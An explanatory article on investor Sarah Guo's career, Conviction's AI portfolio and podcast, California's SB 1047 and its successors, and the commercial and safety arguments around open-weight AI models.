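# Sarah Guo on SB 1047, open-weight AI and AI risk

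## Who is Sarah Guo, and why does their opinion on AI policy carry weight?

Sarah Guo is an American venture capitalist who founded the investment firm Conviction and co-hosts *No Priors*, a podcast about artificial intelligence. Conviction invests only in AI companies, most of them young. In 2024 Guo opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Guo also favors open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

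Guo has built a career on picking companies to invest in, not on AI research or lawmaking. People in the industry listen because several of those picks came early and did well, and because researchers, chief executives and government officials come on Guo's podcast. In August 2026, TIME put Guo on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Sarah Guo*, 2026). Investing also gives Guo a financial stake in how governments treat AI, so what Guo's firm, Conviction, owns matters as much as Guo's reputation.

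### From Goldman Sachs to Conviction

After business school, Guo spent about a year at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and worked on the stock-market listing of Workday, a maker of business software, according to Business Insider's *This ex Goldman Sachs banker is the newest general partner at Greylock* (2018). Workday's co-founder Aneel Bhusri, who was also a partner at the venture firm Greylock, made the introduction that led to Guo joining Greylock in 2013. Guo worked there on business software, infrastructure and cybersecurity, along with some AI. In May 2018 Greylock made Guo a general partner, one of the senior investors who choose a firm's investments and help run it.

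Claims about that promotion have become stronger with retelling. StrictlyVC's *May 15, 2018* (2018), an edition of a venture capital newsletter published on the day of the announcement, described Guo as "one of the first" women to become a general partner in Greylock's 53 years, so Guo may not have been the first. Garfinkle (2025), in *She was one of the youngest general partners in venture capital*, a profile for Fortune, wrote that Guo reached the rank while still in their twenties. A speaker biography, China Institute's *Sarah Guo*, goes further and says Guo was the youngest general partner in Greylock's history. Wikipedia's article, at least in the March 2026 copy on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Sarah Guo*, says the same and cites Garfinkle's profile, which does not make that claim. The claim may still be true, but "one of the youngest" is the more careful wording.

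Guo's personal website also overstates the length of the job, describing the Greylock years as "GP for ~10Y". Guo spent about nine years at the firm in total, and a copy of Guo's CV on Stackforce lists the general partnership as running from May 2018 to June 2022, a little over four years. Sources differ by a month on the departure. The CV and Goldsmith's 2022 *Screentime* column for The Information put it in June, while the Wikipedia article says July. The departure was friendly, since Guo stayed on as a board partner at Greylock.

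Guo was interested in AI before starting the new firm. In 2016 Guo considered leaving Greylock to build an AI language tutor with Andrew Ng, the researcher who founded Google Brain, but dropped the plan because the technology was not ready, as Garfinkle recounted. Three years later Guo wrote a $1.5 million check to the founders of Baseten, who wanted to make AI applications easier to build and run. Baseten made no money for its first four years, according to Forbes' 2026 profile *Sarah Guo Bet Everything On AI Pre-ChatGPT*.

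Conviction opened in October 2022 with a fund of $101 million. TechCrunch's *Carving out conviction around the future of AI with Sarah Guo* reports that Guo was the fund's largest single investor. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, while Guo was still looking for office space. Guo's reputation owes a good deal to this timing, because Conviction's first investors committed their money before ChatGPT drew others into AI in 2023. The timing should not be given too much weight, though, because Guo had already put personal money into Inflection AI, which trained its own large language models, and so knew what such models could do before the public did.

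### What Conviction owns

Conviction invests in early-stage companies, often as the first outside investor. It puts $1 million to $25 million into each, according to *Conviction*, a profile on the website of AI Engineer, a conference for AI developers. Its Embed program offers new founding teams $250,000 each, along with computing credits and help with hiring. Mike Vernal, who had worked at the venture firm Sequoia, joined as a second general partner when Conviction raised its second fund, of $230 million. Conviction has since raised a third, and *Sarah Guo Is Betting Nearly a Billion Dollars* (2026), an article in the newsletter The AI Corner, puts the three funds' total at close to $1 billion. Eight people work at the firm, four of them as investors.

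The link between the holdings and policy depends on the difference between frontier labs and application companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They mostly keep those models on their own servers and charge customers to use them. An application company sells a product built on AI models, such as software for lawyers, whether or not it trains any models itself. The two categories overlap. OpenAI invested early in the legal-software company Harvey, in 2022, and The AI Corner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their own legal tools.

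The terms "open-weight" and "open-source" are easily confused. A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A developer who publishes those numbers has released an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to rebuild the model. Many models called "open-source" are only open-weight. Reporters sometimes hedge, as when Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) mentions "open-source models, or at least open-weight models".

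For most arguments about safety, the difference between open-weight and open-source models matters less than what they have in common. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or see how people use them, whereas a lab can cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time. The difference does matter for claims about transparency, because someone who downloads only the weights learns very little about what went into them.

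Five of Conviction's investments bear on Guo's policy views. Mistral, a French company, trains models and publishes the weights of many of them. Baseten does inference, which means running trained models to produce answers, for customers who would rather not depend on a frontier lab. The other three are application companies. Harvey sells to law firms, Sierra sells customer service agents, and Cognition sells agents that write software. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input.) In April 2025 Garfinkle gave their latest valuations as $6 billion for Mistral, $4.5 billion for Sierra, $3 billion for Harvey and $825 million for Baseten. By the 2026 Forbes profile, Baseten had reached $5 billion, and these five companies plus OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, were worth $62 billion together. These valuations are prices that investors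 agreed on in private funding rounds, and they cover whole companies, of which Conviction owns a part.

Guo's investments are exposed to regulation in different ways. A rule that made it risky to publish weights would affect Mistral directly and shrink the supply of models that Baseten's customers can run. A rule on training very large models would affect Harvey, Sierra and Cognition mainly through what their suppliers charge and whether those suppliers have competitors. Guo therefore has a commercial reason to want open-weight models to stay legal and plentiful, which readers of Guo's opinions should know. That doesn't make the arguments for open-weight models wrong, and Guo may well have made the investments because of those beliefs.

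The AI Corner reports that Guo "has never owned a share of either large lab", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs. According to the newsletter, this is because by 2023 Conviction's fund was too small and the labs were already too big for an early-stage investor. The claim is likely but not established, since it comes from one newsletter and private funds do not have to publish complete lists of their holdings. Guo doesn't seem to have stayed out on principle, as the same article reports Guo saying that Anthropic stock at the market price would be welcome.

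Guo also has financial and personal ties to companies that train large models, so it would be too simple to cast Guo as an outsider with a grudge against the labs. Guo's investments include Mistral, a personal stake in Inflection AI and, according to the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, an early investment by Conviction in Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started. Bret Taylor, who co-founded Sierra, became chair of OpenAI's board in 2023. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who used to work from Conviction's office, joined Anthropic in May 2026, as The AI Corner notes.

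Still, Guo's position is unusual for a venture investor in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of the year, according to PitchBook data published by Axios. Many investors now have a direct interest in the success of those two companies, but Guo's returns depend far more on the frontier labs not capturing the whole market.

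### *No Priors*

Guo hosts the podcast No Priors with Elad Gil, an entrepreneur and investor. According to the show's description, Gil has backed more than 40 companies now worth at least $1 billion each. The description advertises conversations with "the world's leading AI engineers, researchers and founders" and includes questions such as how far away human-level AI is. It lists no publisher other than the hosts.

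A new episode of No Priors comes out roughly every week. An episode list running from late June 2024 to early July 2026 has 100 entries, most of them between half an hour and an hour long. Episodes are usually a conversation with one guest, or with two from the same company. In about one episode in ten, Guo and Gil discuss the news or make predictions without a guest.

Guests over those two years included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the chief executives of Nvidia, Microsoft and Intel. Lina Khan appeared in October 2024, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and several Trump administration officials followed in 2025 and 2026. Few guests focus mainly on the dangers of AI. The clearest example is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, who appeared in March 2025 to discuss national security and model testing.

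At least six of the 100 episodes feature founders of companies in which Conviction has invested: two with Harvey and one each with Sierra, Baseten, OpenEvidence and Sunday Robotics. This is the show's clearest departure from journalism, since newspapers commonly forbid reporters to cover companies whose shares they own, and editors review what reporters write. Guo and Gil can gain when a guest's company does well, and even a guest with no such link may later become an investment, a customer for one of their companies, or a co-investor. They therefore have little reason to press guests hard. But guests talk to them as they would to colleagues, at length and in technical detail, and a general reporter might not know what to ask next.

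The interview format also limits what listeners can learn about Guo. Interviewers often raise a view to hear the guest's answer, or let a claim pass to keep the conversation going, and neither is an endorsement. The episodes without guests are better evidence of Guo's opinions, as is what Guo publishes, including Conviction's letters to its investors.

### What Guo has put in writing

Guo raised policy in *Launching With Conviction*, the 2022 Substack post that announced the firm, published under the name saranormous. In it, Guo plans to invest in "chips, data infrastructure and developer tools, research labs, and AI-native applications", and counts "more open source models" among the things that would lead to a wave of experiments, without specifying which kind of openness. Near the end, Guo names privacy, information integrity, national security and safety as matters for public policy,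 and promises that Conviction will contribute to those discussions together with the companies it funds. Guo mentions safety only in that list, and doesn't describe what might go wrong or what a government should do about it.

The eleven beliefs on Guo's personal website are broader and blunter. The one most obviously relevant to regulation is "Stagnation is indefensible." Under that heading, Guo writes that people who oppose economic and technical progress "are confused about where prosperity comes from", and that entrepreneurship and competition are the only engines known to produce progress reliably. Elsewhere in the list, Guo writes that markets and competition "sort more fairly than any selection committee", that institutions past a certain size mostly gain friction when they add people, and that AI shifts the advantage toward small teams. The last two points would count against large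 labs as well as large regulators.

Most of the list is advice for founders, and none of it mentions AI regulation or catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage through misuse or loss of human control. Its starting presumption is that whoever wants to slow a technology down has the burden of proof. But it would be unfair to read "Stagnation is indefensible" as a verdict on any particular bill, since a person can want much more growth and also want safety tests for a few dangerous products.

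"Fast feedback beats correct theory," Guo writes, meaning that a company learns more quickly by meeting its market than by reasoning in advance. This is sensible for a startup, because a failed product costs money and the founders can try again. It would be contentious if applied to AI safety, because people who worry about catastrophic risk have in mind accidents that leave no second attempt, when feedback comes too late to use. Guo does not address that case on the site. Guo also writes that people act "when they have ownership, consequences, and upside", which might please supporters of regulation, since advocates of legal liability for AI want developers to face consequences.

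## What would SB 1047 have required, and what did Guo say against it?

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required AI developers to take safety precautions and would have let the state sue those whose carelessness did damage. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the legislature approved the final text in August.

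No post, essay or podcast remark by Guo about SB 1047 has been found, so Guo's opposition to the bill remains unconfirmed. The *Open Letter* that asked Governor Newsom for a veto had 228 signatures in mid-September, at least four of them duplicates. The list included several venture investors, but not Guo. Andrew Ng, with whom Guo had once planned to build a language tutor, thanked the leading opponents by name in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He did not name Guo, though he added that there were "far too many others to name".

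Guo and Elad Gil talked without a guest in three episodes of the podcast between July and October 2024, and none of the published descriptions mentions the bill. In July, No Priors' *How AI is opening up new markets* (2024) dealt with startups and established companies. No Priors' *Future of LLM Markets, Consolidation, and Small Models with Sarah and Elad* (2024) came out on September 12, while Newsom was deciding. Its show notes list model prices, competition and nearly seven minutes on how Airbnb and Uber pushed boundaries, which may have touched on regulation. No Priors' *Gaming, Nobel Prizes and At-Risk Businesses in the AI Era* (2024), the first episode without a guest after the veto, covered consumer apps and new models. Guo also has an account on X, where a remark about the bill could easily have gone unnoticed. Other opponents' arguments aren't evidence of Guo's views, but they are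 worth checking against the bill.

### The final text

The final bill, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A model below the cost threshold was therefore not covered, however much computing went into it. From 2027, a state agency could change the required number of operations, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

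The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

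Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm and deal with later modifications of the model, and when it would shut the model down. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

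Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

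The attorney general would also have enforced the bill. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. They would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

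### What changed by August

The April text of the bill, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was harsher in several respects. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes the main changes.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
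| Lying to the state about safety | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
| Penalties for careless practices | Possible before any harm | Only after harm, or when a threat is imminent |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Shutdown duty | In June, unclear for models already released | Only models and copies the developer controls |

Anthropic asked for the limit on lawsuits, which Brookings considers the most significant amendment and a large loss of protective power. Brookings says the amendment confined lawsuits to critical harm, but under the bill's text an ordinary injury or property damage was enough for a penalty. In his detailed *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, called many of the changes strict improvements but granted that the last amendments weakened the bill somewhat.

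Some of the amendments addressed fears that the earlier text did not justify. Critics had said that developers would need to prove a model safe in every use, although the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. Others warned that developers could be jailed for honest mistakes. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), Ng asked how a team could declare under penalty of perjury which harms a model might cause when leading researchers did not know. Brookings replies that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so a wrong prediction would not qualify. The final text still removed the penalty of perjury.

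### A startup with $2 million

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model and spends $2 million fine-tuning it to answer tax questions. SB 1047 would have imposed duties only if the original model met the training thresholds for a covered model. In that case, the company that trained the original model would have had to provide the safety protocol, tests and audits, and meet the bill's other requirements.

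The startup would have owed none of this, because the bill defined a "developer" as someone who carries out the initial training of a covered model or fine-tunes one above the thresholds. At the price implied by the bill's numbers for training, $2 million buys about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold. Ordinary liability law would still have applied to the startup, as it does to any business whose product hurts someone.

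The bill gave original developers duties concerning "covered model derivatives", but a fine-tuned copy counted as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, the startup's $2 million modified copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reads the computing limit for derivatives differently but applies the same $10 million floor.

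This gap may have been a drafting error. The original developer would still have had to assess, in its safety protocol, the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning at any price and the removal of safeguards. Before releasing the weights, the developer would have had to consider what a stranger with $2 million could turn the model into.

Earlier versions would not have put these duties on the startup either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, one of them left outsiders free to retrain a released model without further tests. Under the May 16 version, the original developer would have remained liable however much others altered the model, even if a rival spent $50 million rebuilding it. The final text moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned above the thresholds.

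Ng saw a different danger for small teams in the version from before August, which let the Frontier Model Division change the amount of computing at which it oversaw fine-tuning. He thought the division might one day require even a small team to hire an auditor. The final text gave regulators a similar power over the number of operations, but they could not lower the $10 million floor because it was set in the statute, so the startup would have stayed exempt.

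### Which objections hold up

The example refutes the most common complaint, that the bill would apply to startups. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, claimed that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them predict every use of a model. Brookings lists both claims as misrepresentations of the bill, and it is right about the final text. A company that spends $100 million on computing for one model isn't small, even if it is young. Of Conviction's investments, the model developer Mistral was the most likely to spend that much.

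Startups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped publishing weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics feared this because many startups cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so they build on models from companies such as Meta. Those companies might have decided that the legal risk of releasing weights was too high. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia who signed the letter to Newsom, wrote that the bill would make open release "far too risky" for the big organizations that train such models.

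Li raised one version of this worry about the shutdown duty, arguing that it would kill open-source AI because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. According to Brookings, Li's reading was understandable, because a June 20 amendment had exempted copies outside the developer's control but still applied the duty to "a covered model" without qualification. The August text added the same limit for covered models.

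The worry about liability remains, as Brookings concedes. According to the same commentary, a determined user can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might find that a developer who published the weights of a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care. Supporters answered that such a developer could already be sued. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that software companies wrongly assume the law exempts them. If Calvin is right, the bill added less legal risk than it seemed to. But it did add a public enforcer, penalties tied to training costs, and a written record for a court to examine, all of which a cautious legal department would have noticed.

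How much this would have hurt startups depends on which models companies would have held back. The bill was meant to keep companies from releasing models that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would have been a real loss if they had also withheld harmless ones because nobody could say what "reasonable care" meant. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another signatory, predicted that developers would copy one another's safety practices to stay out of court. The bill's text somewhat supports his prediction, since it made how a company's protocols compared with those of similar developers relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care.

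Ng's main objection was that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He wanted bans on specific abuses, such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and more money for safety research. CalChamber (2024), the news service of California's chamber of commerce, quoted a related complaint from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state. She thought the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation.

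Brookings treats the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a genuine disagreement, which reading the text can't settle. Rules on use work well when the user is a bank or a hospital that a regulator can inspect, but badly against someone planning mass murder, who is already breaking the law. They also do little about a model that causes damage with no one directing it. In those cases, the developer may be the last party that can test the model and withhold it. The objection to regulating models is therefore weakest for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, though someone who thinks those harms are remote can still reasonably prefer that regulators spend their time elsewhere.

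### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for reasons close to Ng's. He wrote in a message quoted by Fortune (2024) that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, and that a future law should focus on high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. He also argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as those the bill covered. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the message in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, objected that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a statement from the senator's office.

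Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li to propose new guardrails. Li also had a stake in the outcome, as the founder of World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million. A report Newsom commissioned became the basis for SB 53, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* described as the "watered-down successor" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

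SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. The developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Leading AI labs did not publicly oppose it, and some supported it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

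New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. According to Mintz, the bill allowed fines of up to $30 million while it awaited the governor's signature. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes small startups more clearly than a computing threshold does. Texas took an approach closer to Ng's. A law signed in June 2025 and effective from January 2026 bans particular uses of AI, such as capturing biometric data without consent and promoting self-harm, according to Mintz.

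Guo has no known comments on these three laws either, and her view of SB 1047 would be a poor guide to her view of them. Wiblin recounts that the policy analyst Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after progress in AI models that reason step by step.

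## Why does Guo favor open-weight models and bet against the largest labs?

Guo's known case for open-weight models is more about business than policy. It has to be pieced together from posts, interviews and Conviction's investments, and some of its steps come from founders Guo backs. Roughly, the argument is that if several suppliers offer models of similar quality, none can charge much more than the others, so inference gets cheaper. Application companies can then switch suppliers or fine-tune their own model, and more of the profit goes to whoever sells the finished product.

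### From cheap inference to profitable products

Guo thinks of inference as a utility. *Baseten*, an undated post Guo wrote as saranormous about the company's $150 million funding round, begins with faucets and light switches and ends with a call to build "the power grid for AI". It lists "open source proliferates" as one reason companies need Baseten's help to run models. The AI Corner reports that Guo applies the same comparison to the frontier labs, which sell answers by the token, a short piece of text, much as a power company sells electricity by the kilowatt-hour. On this view, a lab is a supplier to startups. Guo doesn't predict that the labs will earn thin margins.

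Suppose a company sells a legal assistant for $100 a month and pays a lab $40 of that for inference. If no other model is good enough, the lab can raise its price and the company has to pay. If a comparable open-weight model exists, any firm with the right chips can run it, and the lab has to compete with those firms on price. Tuhin Srivastava, Baseten's chief executive, said in No Priors' *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch* (2026) that running DeepSeek's open-weight model costs perhaps 20% as much as using OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which would cut the $40 bill to $8. Blackbird's *Baseten*, a venture firm's case for the company, puts the saving at 70%, which would cut the bill to $12. Neither source is neutral about Baseten.

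The legal company keeps the savings only if its rivals can't make the same ones. If every legal startup can download the same model, they will undercut one another until customers get most of the benefit. Guo seems to accept this. According to The AI Corner, Guo expects companies with something unique to keep charging for the value of their work, and the others' prices to drift toward the cost of computing plus a margin. That forecast is uncomfortable for someone who invests in application companies, because it means cheap models alone won't make them profitable.

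Srivastava thinks a company's unique data is what users do inside its product. His example was Abridge, whose software drafts notes for doctors during appointments. Doctors edit the drafts, and Abridge can see the edits and, in the hospital's records, some of what happens afterward. It can use this data to fine-tune a model to produce notes that need fewer corrections. A frontier lab doesn't see this data. Open weights help because a company can change a downloaded model however it likes, but can fine-tune a closed model only if the owner allows it.

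Srivastava said that about 95% of the tokens Baseten serves come from running customers' own models, and that almost all of those customers had modified the model. But companies go to Baseten to do this, so the figure is weak evidence about other companies. Blackbird estimates that the most advanced application companies put 30% to 50% of their model spending into custom or open-source models, compared with 5% for the market as a whole.

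Guo asked Srivastava whether Baseten was hurting its own business by making models more efficient. The question was about the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource gets cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Srivastava answered that customers let their agents run longer when inference gets cheaper. Baseten's growth fits that answer. The AI Corner reports that Baseten's inference volume grew fortyfold in 12 months and its revenue twentyfold, so revenue per unit of inference fell by half.

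The labs' token prices, by contrast, rose in 2026, in some cases a hundredfold, according to the same newsletter, which doesn't say for which models. This counts against the first step of the argument, because a supplier with close substitutes shouldn't be able to raise prices much. The increases did send customers looking for substitutes. Dotan (2026), in *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*, wrote in June that high bills had made a cheaper alternative look urgent, but that it was "far from clear" who would make money from it.

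### The 27th priority

According to The AI Corner, Guo expects the labs to be large and valuable and doubts only that they can build every product worth building. Guo attributes this limit to "organisational physics", meaning that a large company has one A-team and other people make most of its products. A startup whose product would be Google's 27th priority is therefore competing with a neglected group inside Google. Guo thinks Anthropic's A-team works on the model itself, with a focus on code and self-improving systems, and sees the company's decision not to make image and video models as a sign of that focus.

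Guo's advice to founders follows from this. In an April 2025 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sarah Guo on AI investing* (2025), Guo told them to build lasting workflows for businesses in underserved fields and to avoid whatever the labs were already optimizing for. Guo also warned against confusing customers who try a product out of curiosity with those who sign multi-year contracts.

The possible market for AI applications is large. According to its description, *The Power of Conviction*, Guo's interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, explains why the opportunities in AI applications dwarf those of earlier technology cycles. One reason Guo gives, according to The AI Corner, is that law, medicine and education pay for labor out of budgets that software companies could never reach. Harvey's revenue tripled in a year to $300 million. It also employs 200 lawyers, many of whom teach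 customers in person how to use the software. A lab can't copy that teaching just by training a better model, although it is an expensive way to sell software.

Guo does not oppose training new models. In mid-2023 Guo thought it made sense for fewer than ten companies to train one from scratch, because each would need 20 to 30 expert researchers, at least 10,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run models) and months of work. By December 2025 Guo saw some protection for investors in new labs. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Guo reasoned that a company that lets a top researcher use $100 million of computing a year will also pay a great deal to hire that person, so a struggling lab can sell itself for its staff. This works only while the largest technology companies keep spending heavily, so an investor who relies on it is partly betting on those companies.

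Other investors have mostly bet directly on the largest companies. The AI Corner reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Waymo took about 65% of a record $300 billion of venture money in the first quarter of 2026. Waymo runs robotaxis, so some of that money has little to do with language models, and funding shows only what investors expect. Anthropic's sales are stronger evidence for the large labs, since its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion in January to $47 billion five months later. Guo's comparison with utilities allows for very large labs, but the more their customers pay them, the less is left for the products built on their models.

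The labs have also started competing with those customers. Blackbird points to OpenAI's coding agent, a leaked app builder from Anthropic and both companies' interest in health care. According to The AI Corner, Guo answers that the labs have tried to build such products and haven't yet succeeded, because it is hard to learn what customers want and to win distribution. That could change if AI agents can write most of the software, since a 27th-priority product may then no longer need an A-team. Guo's theory depends on good engineering teams being scarce, and the labs are working to end that scarcity. The theory holds up better for companies like Harvey, where much of the work is winning the trust of cautious professionals.

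### What Guo asked, and what guests answered

*No Priors* has covered open models several times. For three of the four most relevant episodes, the evidence is a description and a chapter list, which show what the hosts thought worth discussing but not who argued what.

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, appeared on No Priors in November 2023, in *Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution With Arthur Mensch* (2023). The episode's description attributes the claim that open source drives innovation to Mensch, not to the hosts. About seven minutes covered the open-source ecosystem. The next twelve, more than a third of the conversation, covered proposed limits on computing, the threat of bioweapons, and guardrails. So Guo and Gil didn't avoid the safety questions, even with a guest who had good reason to play them down.

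They spent less time on the case against open models in July 2025, when Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, came on No Priors to discuss the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *America’s Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan* (2025) ends with three and a half minutes on "the argument against open source models".

The episode on DeepSeek should be better evidence of Guo's opinion, because it had no guest. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had just drawn worldwide attention with an open-weight model that it said was cheap to train. According to the notes for No Priors' *DeepSeek, Deep Research, and 2025 Predictions with Sarah and Elad* (2025), the hosts debated whether models were becoming interchangeable, and whether being at the frontier was worth more than building on other people's work. They spent about three minutes on the first question, which Guo's economic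 argument depends on. The notes don't record which side she took.

In the transcript of a May 2026 conversation with Srivastava, Guo called it an "existential question" whether independent application companies get to exist alongside the labs. Guo also asked how many of Baseten's tokens came from custom models, how customers should decide when to build one, and what would make one inference company beat another. Srivastava advised companies not to fine-tune until they have a product that people want. Guo asked well-informed investor's questions, but Srivastava made the confident predictions about open models.

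### Conviction's stake in the answer

Conviction owns part of both Mistral and Baseten, so it gains when companies use open-weight models, and through Baseten it can gain even when those models are Chinese. According to The AI Corner, Guo has invested in every Baseten round, writing a larger check each time, and co-led a $1.5 billion round. Baseten was valued at $825 million in April 2025, according to Garfinkle's profile, and at $13 billion by mid-2026. "We own the most from day zero," Guo told Forbes. That May, Guo introduced Srivastava to listeners as Baseten's founder and chief executive without mentioning the investment.

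Guo first invested in Baseten in 2019, long before the argument over open weights, so the investment wasn't an attempt to profit from that argument. It also isn't evidence of an early belief in open-weight models, since Baseten was then selling general tools for machine learning.

The investment could still disappoint even if open-weight models do well. Baseten leases its chips, and Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, reports that some investors doubt the profit margins of companies that do this. These companies have to pay for chips around the clock to be ready for requests, and they compete with the labs for them. Srivastava told Guo and Gil that a good cloud provider now wants a contract of three to five years for about a thousand of Nvidia's newer chips, with 20% to 30% paid in advance. In such a shortage, much of the profit may go to whoever owns the chips rather than to the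 labs or the application companies.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights had become a political issue in Washington by the summer of 2026. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos Forced a $7.4B DeepSeek Fundraise* (2026), a June podcast episode, covered developers' growing use of open-weight models and the resulting regulatory tension under the Trump administration. On July 24, more than 250 organizations signed an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

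Baseten, Mistral and Cognition signed the letter. Conviction isn't on the list of signatories in the copy Microsoft published, although other investment firms are, including Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. The list has only organizations, so Guo isn't on it herself. Conviction's absence is weak evidence of its views, since a small firm may have left the matter to its portfolio companies. Although Anthropic did not sign, OpenAI and Google did, so the letter was not a protest against the largest labs.

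Its signatories concede the main safety objection. They write that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply.

The signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss, and that closed models can also be stolen or misused. They compare open weights with open-source software, which many people consider safer because anyone can inspect it. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code to fix a bug, and a fix doesn't change the copy an attacker already has. The point about defenders is good for cybersecurity, where a model that finds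 a flaw can also help repair it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a new disease as easily as software can be repaired.

### Chinese models and a gap of months

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which complicates the case for them in the United States. In the Baseten episode, Gil asked whether such models might contain hidden "Trojan horses" and whether America needed its own open-weight models. Srivastava replied that a model running on an isolated network can't send data out, and that he had seen no real evidence of a built-in agenda except in some very early models. Isolation does prevent leaks, but it wouldn't stop a model from giving slanted answers or writing insecure code, which are harder to notice.

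Gil suggested that the Chinese government was in effect subsidizing American companies, which get the models so cheaply. Srivastava thought it would be a "massive loss" if America failed to develop open models while five Chinese labs did. Guo didn't give an opinion in that exchange. Krishnan discussed the same competition after leaving the White House, and the summary of Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy* calls Chinese companies "increasingly formidable", particularly in open-weight models.

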